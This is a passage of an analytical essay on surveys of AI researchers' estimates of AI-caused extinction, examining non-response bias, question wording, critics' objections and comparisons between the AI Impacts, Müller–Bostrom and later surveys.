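- People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average.

Some of these differences would have pushed the results in opposite directions. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, so having too few of them made the answers more extreme. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those from Europe and North America, so having too few of them probably lowered the extinction estimates. The comparison is much better evidence than three replies, but it covers only facts that appear on a web page or a publication record, not opinions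 such as whether a non-respondent thinks talk of extinction is absurd.

### Three questions about extinction

In 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts also asked directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It randomly gave each respondent one of several versions of the question, so the groups should have had similar opinions apart from chance differences. The table gives the 2023 results.

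| Cause and period | Answers | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, at any time | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The median for extinction from loss of control was twice the median for extinction from all AI advances, even though loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction and so cannot be more likely. Perhaps respondents found a catastrophe easier to imagine when the question included a mechanism. The difference between the shares of 47% and 51% is small enough to be chance, and because people choose round numbers, a small shift in their answers can move a median from 5% to 10%. The time limit had a more sensible effect, since fewer people gave a high figure when the catastrophe had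 to happen within a century.

The gap between these answers and those to the five-option question is larger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2% for the version about AI advances at any time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4% for the version with the 100-year limit, though it calls this "extinction risk" and leaves out disempowerment. The same pool of respondents had given an extremely bad outcome an average probability of only 9%, even though they were told to assume that HLMI would exist for that question and not for the extinction questions.

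Partition dependence is one possible reason. But the median was 5% for the five-option question and for both of these versions, so the increase in the mean came from answers above the median.

The choice of question therefore affects any comparison with the early surveys. The five-option mean of 9% is the right figure to compare with Müller and Bostrom's 18%, because respondents chose from nearly the same five options. It suggests that concern halved in a decade, whereas the 16.2% would suggest little change. However, much of the apparent halving comes from the two conference groups in the early sample, which have no counterpart in the later one.

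### The dispute over a 15% response rate

Critics questioned the 2023 survey as soon as the results came out. A reader called lilly, commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), doubted the value of surveys with response rates as low as 15%. The reader argued that researchers who were not concerned about AI risk might not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had.

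Grace replied to this kind of criticism in the AI Impacts FAQ. She cited an analysis of 199 online surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, and the expected rate was about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. So the 2023 survey's rate of 15% is normal for a large survey, but a normal rate can still leave a large non-response bias. It was also only about half the TOP100 group's rate. Having 2,704 answers instead of 29 greatly reduces the error due to chance, but it doesn't reduce non-response bias.

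Grace had a better argument, based on respondents who had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about AI, yet their median on the extinction questions was 5%, the same as for everyone. Only 10.3% of respondents chose the highest level of thought, for people with a particular interest in the subject. Grace concluded that worried activists could not have produced the 5% median, and she was probably right.

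Committed sceptics who refuse on principle leave no answers to examine, and a fairly small difference in willingness to reply could have affected the median for "extremely bad". Suppose the 58% of respondents who gave at least 5% had been 1.4 times as likely to reply as everyone else. They would then have made up 0.58 ÷ (0.58 + 0.42 × 1.4) = 49.7% of the people contacted, and the true median would have been just below 5%. AI Impacts found differences in response rate of about this size between demographic groups. Still, a median of 3% or 4% would support much the same conclusion.

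At least one prominent sceptic, former AAAI president Thomas Dietterich, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions, as he explained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024). He objected that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents to assume that people would build HLMI, so almost any result could support an alarming conclusion. His objection to that assumption applies to the five-option question, but not to the three extinction questions, which did not require it and produced figures at least as high.

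Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey because its questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the six venues did not include the conferences on AI ethics. She had ignored her own invitation, and suspected that junior people with less email were more likely to reply. Highly cited authors did reply less often, but their answers were much like everyone else's.

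Scientific American also reported that some researchers suspected AI Impacts' funding had influenced the questions. The group had received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Grace answered that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people thought. She also argued that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should find out. In the FAQ she added that much of the money was spent on paying respondents to reduce bias.

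O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, objected to asking for probabilities, arguing that treating researchers as forecasters hides their uncertainty and the variety of their concerns. In summer 2024, they surveyed authors of AI papers, asking, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Existential risk was named by 3%, malicious use by 11% and misinformation by 9%.

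This result is compatible with the 2023 survey. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The AI Impacts respondents had similar priorities, with 86% saying that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario listed. O'Donovan and colleagues' 3% is good evidence that most AI researchers are not preoccupied with extinction, and a mean of 9% does not imply otherwise.

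The two teams also counted responses differently. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people and reported a response rate of 7.6%, based on the 7,595 who started the survey. Grace put the rate for that survey at 4%, based on the 4,260 responses they analysed. If AI Impacts had counted everyone who opened its 2023 survey, its rate would have been 18% instead of 15%. By either method, a larger share of the people AI Impacts contacted responded.

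### The AGI group's 24% and a changed field

AI Impacts put nearly the same question to thousands of authors with no particular connection to AGI, and their mean answer was 9%, so the technical groups' 6% and 8% were not flukes of tiny samples. The 14% from 2022 suggests that the early figures were, if anything, a little low. All of these surveys could still share a bias, since most people invited to each did not answer.

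The AGI group's 24% was well above both later means, so it is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general thought. Self-selection is an obvious explanation, and its effect can be large. *Views on AI Existential Risk* reports that the audience at a public event on the subject at Harvard University gave a mean of 50.5% before the event on a question adapted from the 2023 survey, compared with 16.2% among the AI authors. The organisers had changed the wording and the answer format, and more than two years had passed, but those differences are unlikely to explain all of a 34-point gap.

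The alternative is that AGI researchers knew more about the danger. The 2023 survey is of limited help here because two tables in the appendix to *Thousands of AI Authors* conflict. In one, 71% of the people who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, against 34% of those who had thought little about them. The other gives both groups a median of 5%. If 71% of a group answer more than 10%, its median must also be above 10%, so at least one of the tables is wrong. The extinction questions point to a smaller difference, with a median of 9% among people who had thought more and 5% among those who had thought less. Even that difference could arise because worried people think about the subject more.

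None of the later surveys used the five-option question with people at an AGI conference, so they cannot show whether that community was still unusual in having both high hopes and high fears.

The close match between the TOP100 authors' 8% and the later 9% could also be partly a coincidence. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years, so they started around 2018, long after Müller and Bostrom closed their survey and after deep learning had transformed the field. Older researchers might have become more worried while less worried newcomers joined, leaving the average about the same. Researchers would have had to question the same people twice to find out.

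Opinion may have moved again since 2023. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems). When AI Impacts asked in 2023 what rate of progress would make people most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower one. The two questions are too different to measure a trend, and neither is about the probability of a catastrophe.
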